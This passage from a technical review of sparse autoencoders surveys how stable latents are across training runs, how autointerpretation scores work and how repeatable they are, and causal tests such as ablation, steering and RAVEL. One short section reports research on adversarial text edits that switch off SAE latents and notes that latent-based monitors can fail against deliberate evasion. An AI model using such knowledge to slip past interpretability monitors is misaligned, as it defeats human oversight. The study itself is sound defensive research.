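Leask and colleagues found their 94% agreement in GPT-2 dictionaries that were narrower than Paulo and Belrose's and used ReLU instead of TopK. The matching rule probably explains little of the gap between the two results, because Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share when they matched latents by nearest neighbour.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that high agreement is achievable. Their score is the average similarity of the matched pairs:

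$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big|\cos(d_i^{A},\, d_{\pi(i)}^{B})\big|$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M scored 0.80. This is the mean similarity across pairs, not the fraction of latents that the runs shared. For example, the score would be 0.80 if 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.38. If every pair had a similarity of 0.69, the score would be 0.69, but no pair would reach the usual threshold.

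The test was also easier because Song and colleagues left out the encoder directions, used narrower dictionaries, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. They report that latents that fire often agree much better across runs than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most frequent group and 0.51 for the rarest.

The two papers have different results on which design is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK, but Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK scored highest. Many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries fired very rarely, which lowered their average score.

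The share of latents that recur across training runs varies widely, even on one layer of one small model. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. With 64 active latents, 64% had a similar decoder direction in both of two other runs. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, used the same layer and 16,384 latents, and fewer than 10% had a similar direction in another run. A figure such as "30% shared" therefore applies to a particular training recipe, not to SAEs in general.

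### Stable and unstable latents

Two or three training runs are too few to distinguish a latent that usually reappears from one that reappeared by luck. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2. They estimated each latent's reappearance probability as the share of the other 95 dictionaries that had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. They call a latent stable if this probability is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

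The researchers then compared removing stable latents from the reconstruction with removing four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents fire less than half as often. Removing the stable latents still reduced explained variance and worsened the model's predictions far more. Unstable latents more often responded to surface patterns such as punctuation or word fragments.

Longer training helped only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents were still unstable. The sparsity rule also mattered, as these dictionaries of 16,384 latents show:

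| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |

The individual directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, but the main directions of the space they spanned in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents of another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides the same subspace differently.

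They reproduced this effect with artificial activations in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had generic directions, and another 20 lay in a single plane. Trained SAEs found the generic features in nearly every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, even though the SAEs recovered the plane itself.

This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it produces most of them in language models. The subspace in GPT-2 is also not very small, with an effective dimension of 59–65% of the activation's 768 dimensions (roughly 450–500), compared with about 80% for the stable latents.

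A loose threshold could also make latents look stable when they are not, because a latent in a crowded part of the space might pass by resembling an unrelated latent in the other run. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when matched latents fire. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched pairs and at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matches were genuine. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, latents with close neighbours in their own dictionary were the most likely to reappear. Six statistics from a single run, including how close a latent's neighbours are, ranked a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

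### Does a matched latent do the same thing?

Two training runs can learn similar decoder directions but activate different latents on the same token. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M with 40 active latents per token. Matched decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active latents had an overlap (intersection over union) of only 0.40, which means about 23 of the 40 latents were the same.

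In November 2026, Li, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether ablating a latent and ablating its match have the same effect on a network's output. Li used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. If $\delta$ is the change from ablating the original latent and $\delta'$ the change from ablating its match, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

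The sums run over a set of images, and a pair passes if $\epsilon \le 0.25$. In the three main settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when the second dictionary kept random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

A close match was necessary in these settings but not sufficient. In the 12% setting, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7 still failed. A label or intervention developed for one dictionary therefore needs retesting before it is applied to the matched latent in another.

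More training data does not guarantee that two runs find the same latents either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller budgets. But in BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test was 2% at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

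So one dictionary can work about as well as another long before the two share the same latents. This experiment varied the amount of data and did not compare seeds directly. In two of three published examples, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. Agreement could well have been lower with different seeds.

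### What the theory guarantees

Classical dictionary learning has uniqueness theorems. They assume that every activation is $x = Af$, where the columns of $A$ are the true directions and the code $f$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. The main requirement, called the spark condition, is that no two codes with at most $k$ nonzero entries produce the same activation.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that a sufficiently varied sample then has only one solution. Any dictionary of the same width that reproduces the sample exactly, with at most $k$ active latents per activation, must contain the true directions, apart from their order and scale. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the result to noisy data, where the error in the directions is at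 most proportional to the noise. If the dictionary is somewhat too wide, the theorem can still guarantee that it contains some of the true directions.

SAEs for language models don't meet these assumptions. Their reconstructions have large errors, and composite latents break the spark condition. If a dictionary contains $d_1$, $d_2$ and a latent that points along $d_1 + d_2$, the activation $d_1 + d_2$ has two exact codes, one with two active latents and one with a single latent.

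The spark condition also requires the activations to have at least $2k$ dimensions if the dictionary has $2k$ or more latents. Lim and colleagues' activations had 512 dimensions, so $k = 256$ was the largest value that could satisfy this requirement. At that setting, only 3% of latents were stable. Most of the others were dead, but even among live latents, only about 16% were stable.

The data must also contain many combinations of features. Hillar and Sommer's first theorem uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ samples for $m$ features with $k$ active. That is 940,800 samples for 16 features with three active, but more than $10^{360}$ for 16,384 features with 64 active. The theorem shows that this many samples is enough, and fewer may do. But more text would not supply every combination, because real concepts do not combine freely.

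Finally, the theorems describe perfect solutions, which training does not reach. The SAE loss has many local optima, and Nelson and colleagues argue that the usual one-step encoder is too weak to find the right code even when the dictionary is correct. They also prove that some dictionaries allow two encoders to reconstruct equally well with different active latents, so two runs that learn the same dictionary may still activate different latents.

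### Making dictionaries more stable

Nelson and colleagues tried to bring SAEs closer to the theory by allowing negative latent strengths, penalising overlap between latents that might fire together, and replacing the one-step encoder with a five-step one. On artificial data with independent random directions, these changes raised the overlap in active latents between runs from 0.11 to 0.997. On Pythia-160M, negative strengths alone raised it from 0.40 to 0.63, but the full method lowered it to 0.38, even though it reconstructed activations best. The full method's success on data that satisfy the theory evidently did not carry over to real activations.

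Jedryszek and Crook instead added a small penalty on the squared weights of a TopK SAE. The share of live latents that passed the strict test across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at $k = 40$, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose much less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that the penalty mostly selects a better dictionary size, but they did not train a small unpenalised dictionary for comparison.

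The penalty also seemed to improve steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to the model's activations to change its output. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 sampled latents, which had no valid explanation. If those count as failures, the rate is 8%.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. The method takes a lot of compute because it requires several complete training runs first. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) proposes giving the latents a fixed order during training, which requires only one run.

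### Are the latents real, or only the space they span?

The stable latents reappear in almost every run, fire on the same tokens and account for most of the reconstruction, so the disagreement between runs probably doesn't mean that no latent is real. But stability does not prove that a latent is correct. Absorption and hedging both lower the training loss, so different runs can end up with the same errors. Several of these studies also trained every run on the same data in the same order, which probably increased the agreement between them.

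Another interpretation is that the subspace is real but its division into latents is arbitrary. This fits the artificial plane and the shared subspaces in GPT-2, and it would make labels for individual unstable latents misleading. But if two runs only used different axes for the same subspace, a weighted sum of latents from one run might replace a latent from the other. Li fitted such sums, and they produced good matches for at most 11 of the weakly matched pairs in any setting. The runs may still share a subspace but divide the inputs differently, and a fixed weighted sum could not correct for that.

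Some unstable latents may be surplus. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 latents on 80 artificial features. The best matches to the true features had an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs scored only 0.77 against each other. The comparison with the true features uses only 80 of the 160 latents, while the comparison between runs uses all of them, so both dictionaries could contain nearly all the true features and still disagree on the rest. This would help explain why agreement falls as dictionaries get wider.

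The arbitrary-division account is therefore plausible for only part of a dictionary. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds and treating a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition. If a claim depends on a particular latent, an average over the dictionary is not enough, and the researcher should check whether that latent reappears in other runs and has the same effect there.

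## How can we tell whether a latent has a clear meaning?

A latent can reappear in every training run and still fire on unrelated texts. To find out whether it has a clear meaning, researchers collect texts on which it fires, describe what they have in common, and check how well the description predicts when the latent fires on other texts. The result depends a good deal on which texts they choose.

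### Ratings by people

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared latents with neurons in their one-layer language model. One member of the team rated both without knowing which were which. The rater looked at the tokens each unit made more likely and at texts from 11 levels of activation strength, spaced evenly between zero and the maximum. The 14-point rating covered the rater's confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fit the texts and the predicted tokens. Across 412 ratings of 162 latents and neurons, the median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant the rater could not form a hypothesis.

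Crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) also found latents clearer than neurons, but by a smaller margin. On an interpretability scale from 0 to 100, random neurons averaged 32.6 and random latents 52.8. Latents that the researchers had already linked to the model's behaviour averaged 62.3 for one task and 81.5 for another. The latents that papers discuss in detail may therefore be clearer than most latents in the dictionary.

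Differences between SAE designs are much harder to detect. In the blind comparison of Gated and ReLU SAEs, five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. Gated latents scored only 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. In a later study of 81 dictionaries by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, five people gave Gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents similar ratings. Raters in the first study were asked for an explanation of the strongest-activating examples in particular, while those in the second saw examples from the full range of activation strengths.

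### Descriptions by language models

People cannot rate every latent in a dictionary of millions, so researchers usually give the job to language models. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a widely used procedure:

1. They run the model on 10 million tokens and record where each latent fires.
2. For each latent, they show a second language model 40 texts of 32 tokens each. They mark the tokens on which the latent fires and list how strongly it does so. The second model then writes a description.
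3. They give the description to a judge, also a language model, which uses it to predict where the latent fires in other texts.

The autointerpretation score measures how good the predictions are. There are three common versions, which differ in what the judge has to predict.

| Score | The judge's task | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the latent's strength on every token | 0.60 | $3,600–18,700 |
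| Detection | Say whether the latent fires anywhere in a text | 0.59 | $590 |
| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent fires | 0.69 | $680 |

The simulation score, which OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons, is the correlation between the predicted and actual activation strengths. It depends mostly on whether a description identifies the right tokens, and less on whether it gets the strengths right. A description can score well on detection by identifying the right kind of text, even if it is wrong about the token, and on fuzzing by identifying the right tokens, even if it is wrong about the context.

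Suppose a latent fires on "the" in mathematical text, but its description is just "the word *the*". The description can do well on fuzzing because the marked tokens match it, but it does badly on detection because almost every English text contains "the". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

The human ratings in the table cover only 81 latents. A smaller study in *C²R* (2026) had three people do the judge's task for 30 latents. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. Each person made 450 predictions, or 15 per latent, so one different answer changes a latent's score by about 7 percentage points. The judge can therefore agree with people on nearly every text and still rank the latents differently.

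A latent with a clear meaning may still get a low score because its description is poor or because it is easier to describe by its effect on the model's output. A high score does not prove that the model learned the concept, since Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, often found similar scores for networks with random weights.

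### What the strongest examples hide

The quickest way to interpret a latent is to read the texts on which it fires most strongly, but a second meaning that produces only moderate activations may not appear in them. If the latent fires 10,000 times in a sample, the top 20 examples are 0.2% of its firings.

This problem is older than SAEs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and those from a collection of novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Across four collections of text, the paper found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

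They also tested random directions in BERT's activation space. Two annotators both saw a pattern in the top ten sentences for 82% of the random directions and 80% of the neurons, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences. This is probably because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another, whether or not the direction means anything. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster furthest along a given direction differs between datasets. Sparse latents may do better than the neurons and dense directions tested here, but the results show that a clear pattern in the top examples from one dataset is weak evidence of a single meaning.

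How clear a latent's meaning seems can depend on which activation levels are sampled. Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script is a good example, because a program can recognise Arabic characters. When the latent's activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, compared with 25% when it was barely active and 81% across all its firings.

The latent looks almost perfect in its top examples but unreliable in its weakest. Even 25% is far above chance, since only 0.13% of the training tokens were Arabic. If the latent were used to detect Arabic, about one alarm in five would be false. Ignoring activations below 5 would remove most false alarms but also miss the Arabic tokens on which the latent fires weakly.

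The choice of examples also affects the descriptions. When Paulo and colleagues showed the second model only the strongest examples, it wrote concise descriptions that rarely matched texts where the latent did not fire, but they missed many weaker firings. Descriptions based on examples from the full range of firing strengths covered more of the firings but were sometimes too broad to be useful. A test that uses only the strongest examples would not reveal the weaker firings that the narrower descriptions miss.

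### Rare latents and balanced tests

The choice of texts on which the latent doesn't fire also matters. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), for example, uses 50 texts on which the latent fires, spread across ten levels of activation, and 50 random texts. This balance makes the test efficient, but it doesn't reflect ordinary text, where most latents rarely fire.

Suppose a description leads to the right answer on 90% of firing texts and 90% of silent ones. Its accuracy on a balanced test is 0.90. Now suppose that it has the same error rates on individual tokens and that the latent fires on 0.1% of them. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, the results would be:

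| | Description predicts firing | Description predicts silence |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fires (100 tokens) | 90 | 10 |
| Latent is silent (99,900 tokens) | 9,990 | 89,910 |

The description flags 10,080 tokens, but the latent fires on only 90 of them, or 0.9%. The share of correct flags is higher for whole texts. If the firings are scattered at random, about 3% of 32-token texts contain one, and about 23% of the flagged texts would be correct.

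The description would have to be right on about 99.9% of silent tokens for half of the flagged tokens to be correct. Fifty silent examples are far too few to check this, because even if the judge makes no mistakes on them, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

As with linear probes, random negative examples make the test too easy. For the latent that fires on "the" in mathematical text, even the description "mathematics" would score well. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that how they select negative examples needs more work.

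Testing only on random text would create the opposite problem. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither, so always predicting that the latent won't fire gets a perfect score, even if the description is wrong. A test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing texts is better, but may still be too generous. If the two meanings are equally common, the description "Socrates" is right on half of the firing texts and nearly all of the others, so its accuracy is about 0.75.

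A better approach is to measure error rates separately on texts where the latent fires and texts where it doesn't, with many more of the latter, and then combine the two rates using the latent's actual firing rate.

### Are the most active latents the clearest?

Zhang and Wang propose a ranking test. A judge sees three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's activation range, and orders them using only the description. Guessing succeeds one time in six. In a test on 80 artificial latents, they compared the correct description with one that swapped the strong and medium cases. The ranking test gave the correct description the higher score for all 80 latents, compared with at most 22 for tests based only on whether the latent fires.

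The ranking test is a better check on whether a description captures how strongly a latent activates. It does not solve the base-rate problem, because its mix of texts also differs greatly from ordinary text.

They applied the test to more than 28,000 latents from over 600 dictionaries and grouped the latents by dominance, which is a latent's average share of the total latent strength on a token. The judge ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was 5–6 percentage points in TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries, but there was no significant gap in Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries. The gap remained when the researchers compared latents that fire about equally often.

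The overall difference is small, but an average over the whole dictionary can understate it, as with dense latents. The ten latents that fire most often account for a median of 7.8% of the total strength. If their descriptions are poor, many explanations that use the dictionary will be poor too. Zhang and Wang also say that dominant latents contribute most to the model's computation. Dominance alone cannot establish this, because it measures a latent's strength, not its effect on the output.

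They also found that dominant latents more often have near-duplicates, which they define as latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as active latents overall.

In one dictionary for Pythia-160M, for example, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, but they fired 316 and 57 times and on the same token only 7 times. Each latent has a simple description, so testing one latent at a time would not reveal the overlap. The overlap does not make them redundant, because at a similarity of 0.74, almost half of each direction's squared length is not shared with the other.

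### How repeatable are the scores?

An autointerpretation score also depends on choices unrelated to the dictionary. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored about 250 latents per experiment, changing one choice at a time. They varied the collection of text, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description.

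They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value of 1 means each latent gets the same score every time. A value near 0 means a latent's score on one run is almost useless for predicting its score on the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

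| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

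(Purity measures whether the texts that activate a latent most strongly are the ones that express the described concept.)

Rewording the description made little difference to most scores, but drawing new examples from the same collection changed them almost completely. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring latents in two different draws overlapped about as much as they would by chance. A researcher who picks the "most interpretable" latents from a single draw may therefore be picking mostly at random.

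Low repeatability across collections is not always a fault, because a latent may have a clear meaning in code but none in encyclopedia articles. However, the scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which both contain a lot of general web text.

The choice of SAE design accounted for much less of the variance, at most 11%. That maximum was in the detection scores for Apertus-8B, where the collection of text accounted for 50%. In the simulation scores for Pythia-160M, the design accounted for less than 7% and the draw for 59%.

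Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that comparisons between papers may reflect differences in procedure more than differences between dictionaries. This is convincing for papers that use different text, because the mean simulation score for Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four text collections, and testing more latents would not remove such a shift. The evidence against comparisons within a paper is weaker, because sampling noise should mostly cancel in an average over many latents. A researcher who scores two dictionaries on the same texts can therefore still detect a difference between them.

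The study covers only three SAE designs, one layer of each model and one judge. It also does not settle which score to use. Fuzzing was the least repeatable overall, but Paulo and colleagues found that it agreed best with human ratings. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several draws and treating an intraclass correlation below 0.5 as a warning.

### Comparing latents with human labels

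Another approach skips the written description and compares latents with labels that people have already given the data. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for SAEs trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They treated each latent as either on or off for an image and looked for the latents whose firing best matched a label such as "striped belly".

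Because a dictionary may split a concept across several latents, the method allows more than one latent to match a label. Suppose 100 images have striped bellies, one latent fires on 60 of them, and another fires on the other 40. If neither fires on anything else, the first latent has an F1 score of 0.75, while the two together score 1. The method picks the best-matching latent, removes the images it covers, and repeats until adding another latent no longer improves the score.

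A wide dictionary has more latents, so some will match a label by luck. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an SAE with random weights.

A latent could still match a label because it responds to something that often appears with it, such as a typical background. To test for this, the researchers made pairs of synthetic images that differ in a single attribute, such as a solid or striped belly. From the solid belly to the striped one, latents matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. Of the measures they tested, only the matching score and this paired-image score reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones.

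Wider dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less correctly to the paired images, so the researchers recommend a moderate width. This is good evidence that a better statistical match can come with a worse response to the concept itself. The method can only test concepts that annotators labeled, so a latent with a clear meaning outside that list gets no credit.

### Small changes to the text

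None of these tests uses text or images designed to make the dictionary give misleading results. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for small changes to a text that alter which latents fire. They succeeded in most settings, using public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. They could switch off latents that had seemed to have clear, consistent meanings.

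Ordinary changes had a smaller effect. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the sets of most active latents by about 30%, but did not turn any of the individual latents under study on or off. Some of this drop in overlap is reasonable, because many latents respond to particular words.

Linear probes trained to detect broad concepts, such as whether a request was harmful, gave nearly the same answers before and after the adversarial changes. This suggests that the latents are more fragile than the model's representation of those concepts. It does not show that probes would be safer monitors, because Li and colleagues designed the changes to affect the latents, not the probes. Even so, a latent whose description holds up on ordinary text may fail as a monitor when someone is trying to avoid detection.

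## Does the model use what a latent represents?

A latent can fire on exactly the texts that fit its description and still have no effect on what the model writes. Observing that a latent fires on French text establishes only a correlation. Whether its direction causes the model to predict French words depends on the later layers, and testing this requires changing the activation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that even a decoder direction that exactly matches a true feature isn't enough, because the encoder may never fire when that feature is present.

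### Three ways to intervene

Ablation sets a latent's strength to zero to test whether the output depended on its contribution. The test needs a control, because removing any active latent may disturb the model somewhat. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that assign arbitrary labels to sets of words. When they ablated nine TopK latents that were active on nearly all of these prompts, accuracy fell from 100% to 18%. When they instead ablated nine other latents with similar firing rates and strengths, accuracy was still 94% on average.

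If ablating a latent has no effect, the model may still use the concept, because another latent may write the same direction or later layers may compensate. The SAE's reconstruction error can also affect the result. Chanin and colleagues prevent this by adding the error back, but any part of the concept inside the error then remains in the activation. For single latents, Hoang and colleagues instead use the unablated reconstruction as the baseline, so both runs start from an imperfect activation.

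Steering raises the latent's strength. If the output changes as expected, the direction can control the model, but the model may not normally use it that way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls for more evidence before describing a direction as a variable the model itself uses, such as the same effect on other kinds of text. Strong steering can also produce activations unlike any the model normally computes.

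A third test gives the latent the value it has on another input. After "The teacher", a model should assign "is" a higher probability than "are". If setting one latent to its value on "The teachers" makes "are" more probable than "is", the model's output depends on that latent for this pair of inputs. The new value is realistic, but its combination with the other latents' values may not be.

Running the model once per latent is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects with gradients. If $m$ is the quantity of interest, such as the difference in log-probability between "are" and "is", the estimated effect of a swap is

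$$\Delta m \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\big(f_i^{\text{new}} - f_i\big)$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every latent. The estimate can be badly wrong when $m$ is not linear in the latent's strength $f$. Suppose $m = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ and $f$ is 6. Ablation lowers $m$ from 0.998 to 0.5, a drop of 0.498, but using the gradient at 6 gives an estimated drop of only 0.015. Averaging the gradient over ten points between 0 and 6 gives a much closer estimate of 0.57. *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses this kind of average because the single gradient underestimated effects in the model's earliest layers.

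### Changing the country but not the language

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) uses swaps to test whether a dictionary separates different facts about the same thing. For example, Paris is in France and its people speak French. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues include in SAEBench, the test works as follows:

1. They encode the model's activations on the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo".
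2. They train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris.
3. They decode the result, put it back into the model, and let the model complete sentences about Paris's country and language.
4. They average two success rates: how often the country changes to Japan (cause) and how often the language stays French (isolation).

Copying every latent should change both answers, giving a cause score near 1 and an isolation score near 0. Copying none gives the reverse. In either case the two scores average about 0.5, so only a higher average is evidence of separation.

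A high score also doesn't mean that one latent represents the country. When Hoang and colleagues ran the city–country test on dictionaries of 65,536 latents, the mask selected 2,828 latents in a TopK dictionary and 12,900 in a ReLU one. They also cite work in which SAEs with frozen random weights matched trained ones at causal editing.

### Comparison with a supervised dictionary

A poor result could mean that the dictionary is bad or that the model's activations don't allow clean edits. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) distinguished these possibilities by building a good dictionary from labels. In its task, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced the computation to three variables: the name to output, the repeated name, and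 the order in which the two names first appear.

Their supervised dictionary has one vector for each value of each variable. Each vector is the average activation over prompts with that value minus the overall average. The overall average plus three such vectors approximates an activation. To replace Mary with another name, they subtract Mary's vector and add the other name's. They compared this dictionary with SAEs trained either on prompts from the task or on general web text.

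| Test | Supervised dictionary | SAEs trained on the task | SAEs trained on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation: the model can do the task from the reconstruction | Good | Clearly worse | Worse still |
| Control: changing a few vectors edits one variable | Over 80% agreement with the correct edit, using one swap | Works for name order and slightly for the output name, with more changes | Often needs 32 or more changes |
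| Interpretation: entries match the task's variables | By construction | Many latents match | Many of the latents active on the task match |

The SAEs were therefore better at interpretation than at control. On the control test, SAEs trained on web text did no better than task SAEs with frozen random decoder directions. The supervised dictionary could make the edits, so the activations themselves did not prevent them.

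Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE can miss a variable the model uses. At one attention head, the output name and the repeated name had about equal effects on the answer, but the SAEs learned many latents for the output name and few for the repeated name. The vectors for the output name were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, more latents for the repeated name appeared. These were early L1 dictionaries that the researchers hadn't tuned exhaustively, so later designs might do better.

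### Effects that pass through the error

*Sparse Feature Circuits* writes each activation as $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$ and treats the SAE's error $\epsilon$ as a node in the computation, so that effects passing through the error are included. It then estimates the effect of every latent and every error on an output, and keeps the nodes with the largest effects as a circuit.

They applied this to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using dictionaries whose errors were 1–15% of the variance. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, relative to a baseline with every node set to its average value, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison favours the feature circuits, because each error counts as one node but is a whole vector that can contain many features. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how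 well any circuit could perform. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage.

So a small share of the variance can carry information the task depends on. The errors' share of the total effect varied, and tended to be smaller for better dictionaries. Ablating a few important nodes eliminated the model's performance even when all the errors stayed in place, so the errors were not enough on their own.

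The same paper gives good evidence that people can sometimes predict a latent's effect from its meaning. The researchers trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession predicted the label equally well. One researcher inspected the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. On a balanced test set, ablating those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5% and lowered its agreement with gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

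### Latents that detect and latents that act

A latent's effect on the output often differs in meaning from the texts that activate it. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent describe both for 250 latents of Gemma-2-2B. Both descriptions passed their tests for 215 latents, and for 70.7% of these the two meanings differed. Most of the differing meanings were related. For example, one latent fires on tourism and promotes destinations like Malibu and Kauai. In 7% of cases, the two meanings had no established connection. One such latent fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

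Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, score a latent's input and output roles separately. They multiply the latent's decoder direction by the model's final matrix to find the 20 tokens it would promote most if it acted directly on the output. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, lowering the score if that token's rank is low.

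In two Gemma 2 models, latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, those in the last third tended to have high output scores, and few latents had both. A layer-8 latent that fires on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Steering with it did nothing useful at moderate strength and produced "school school school" at high strength. Steering with a layer-22 latent that has an output score of 0.81 produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

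The output score also helped to choose latents for steering. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, a language model rates each text on how well it expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows instructions, and the combined score runs from 0 to 2. On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to AxBench's published SAE scores, which were lower than those in their own unfiltered run. The filter also drops concepts whose latents score badly, so it doesn't provide a latent that steers well for every concept.

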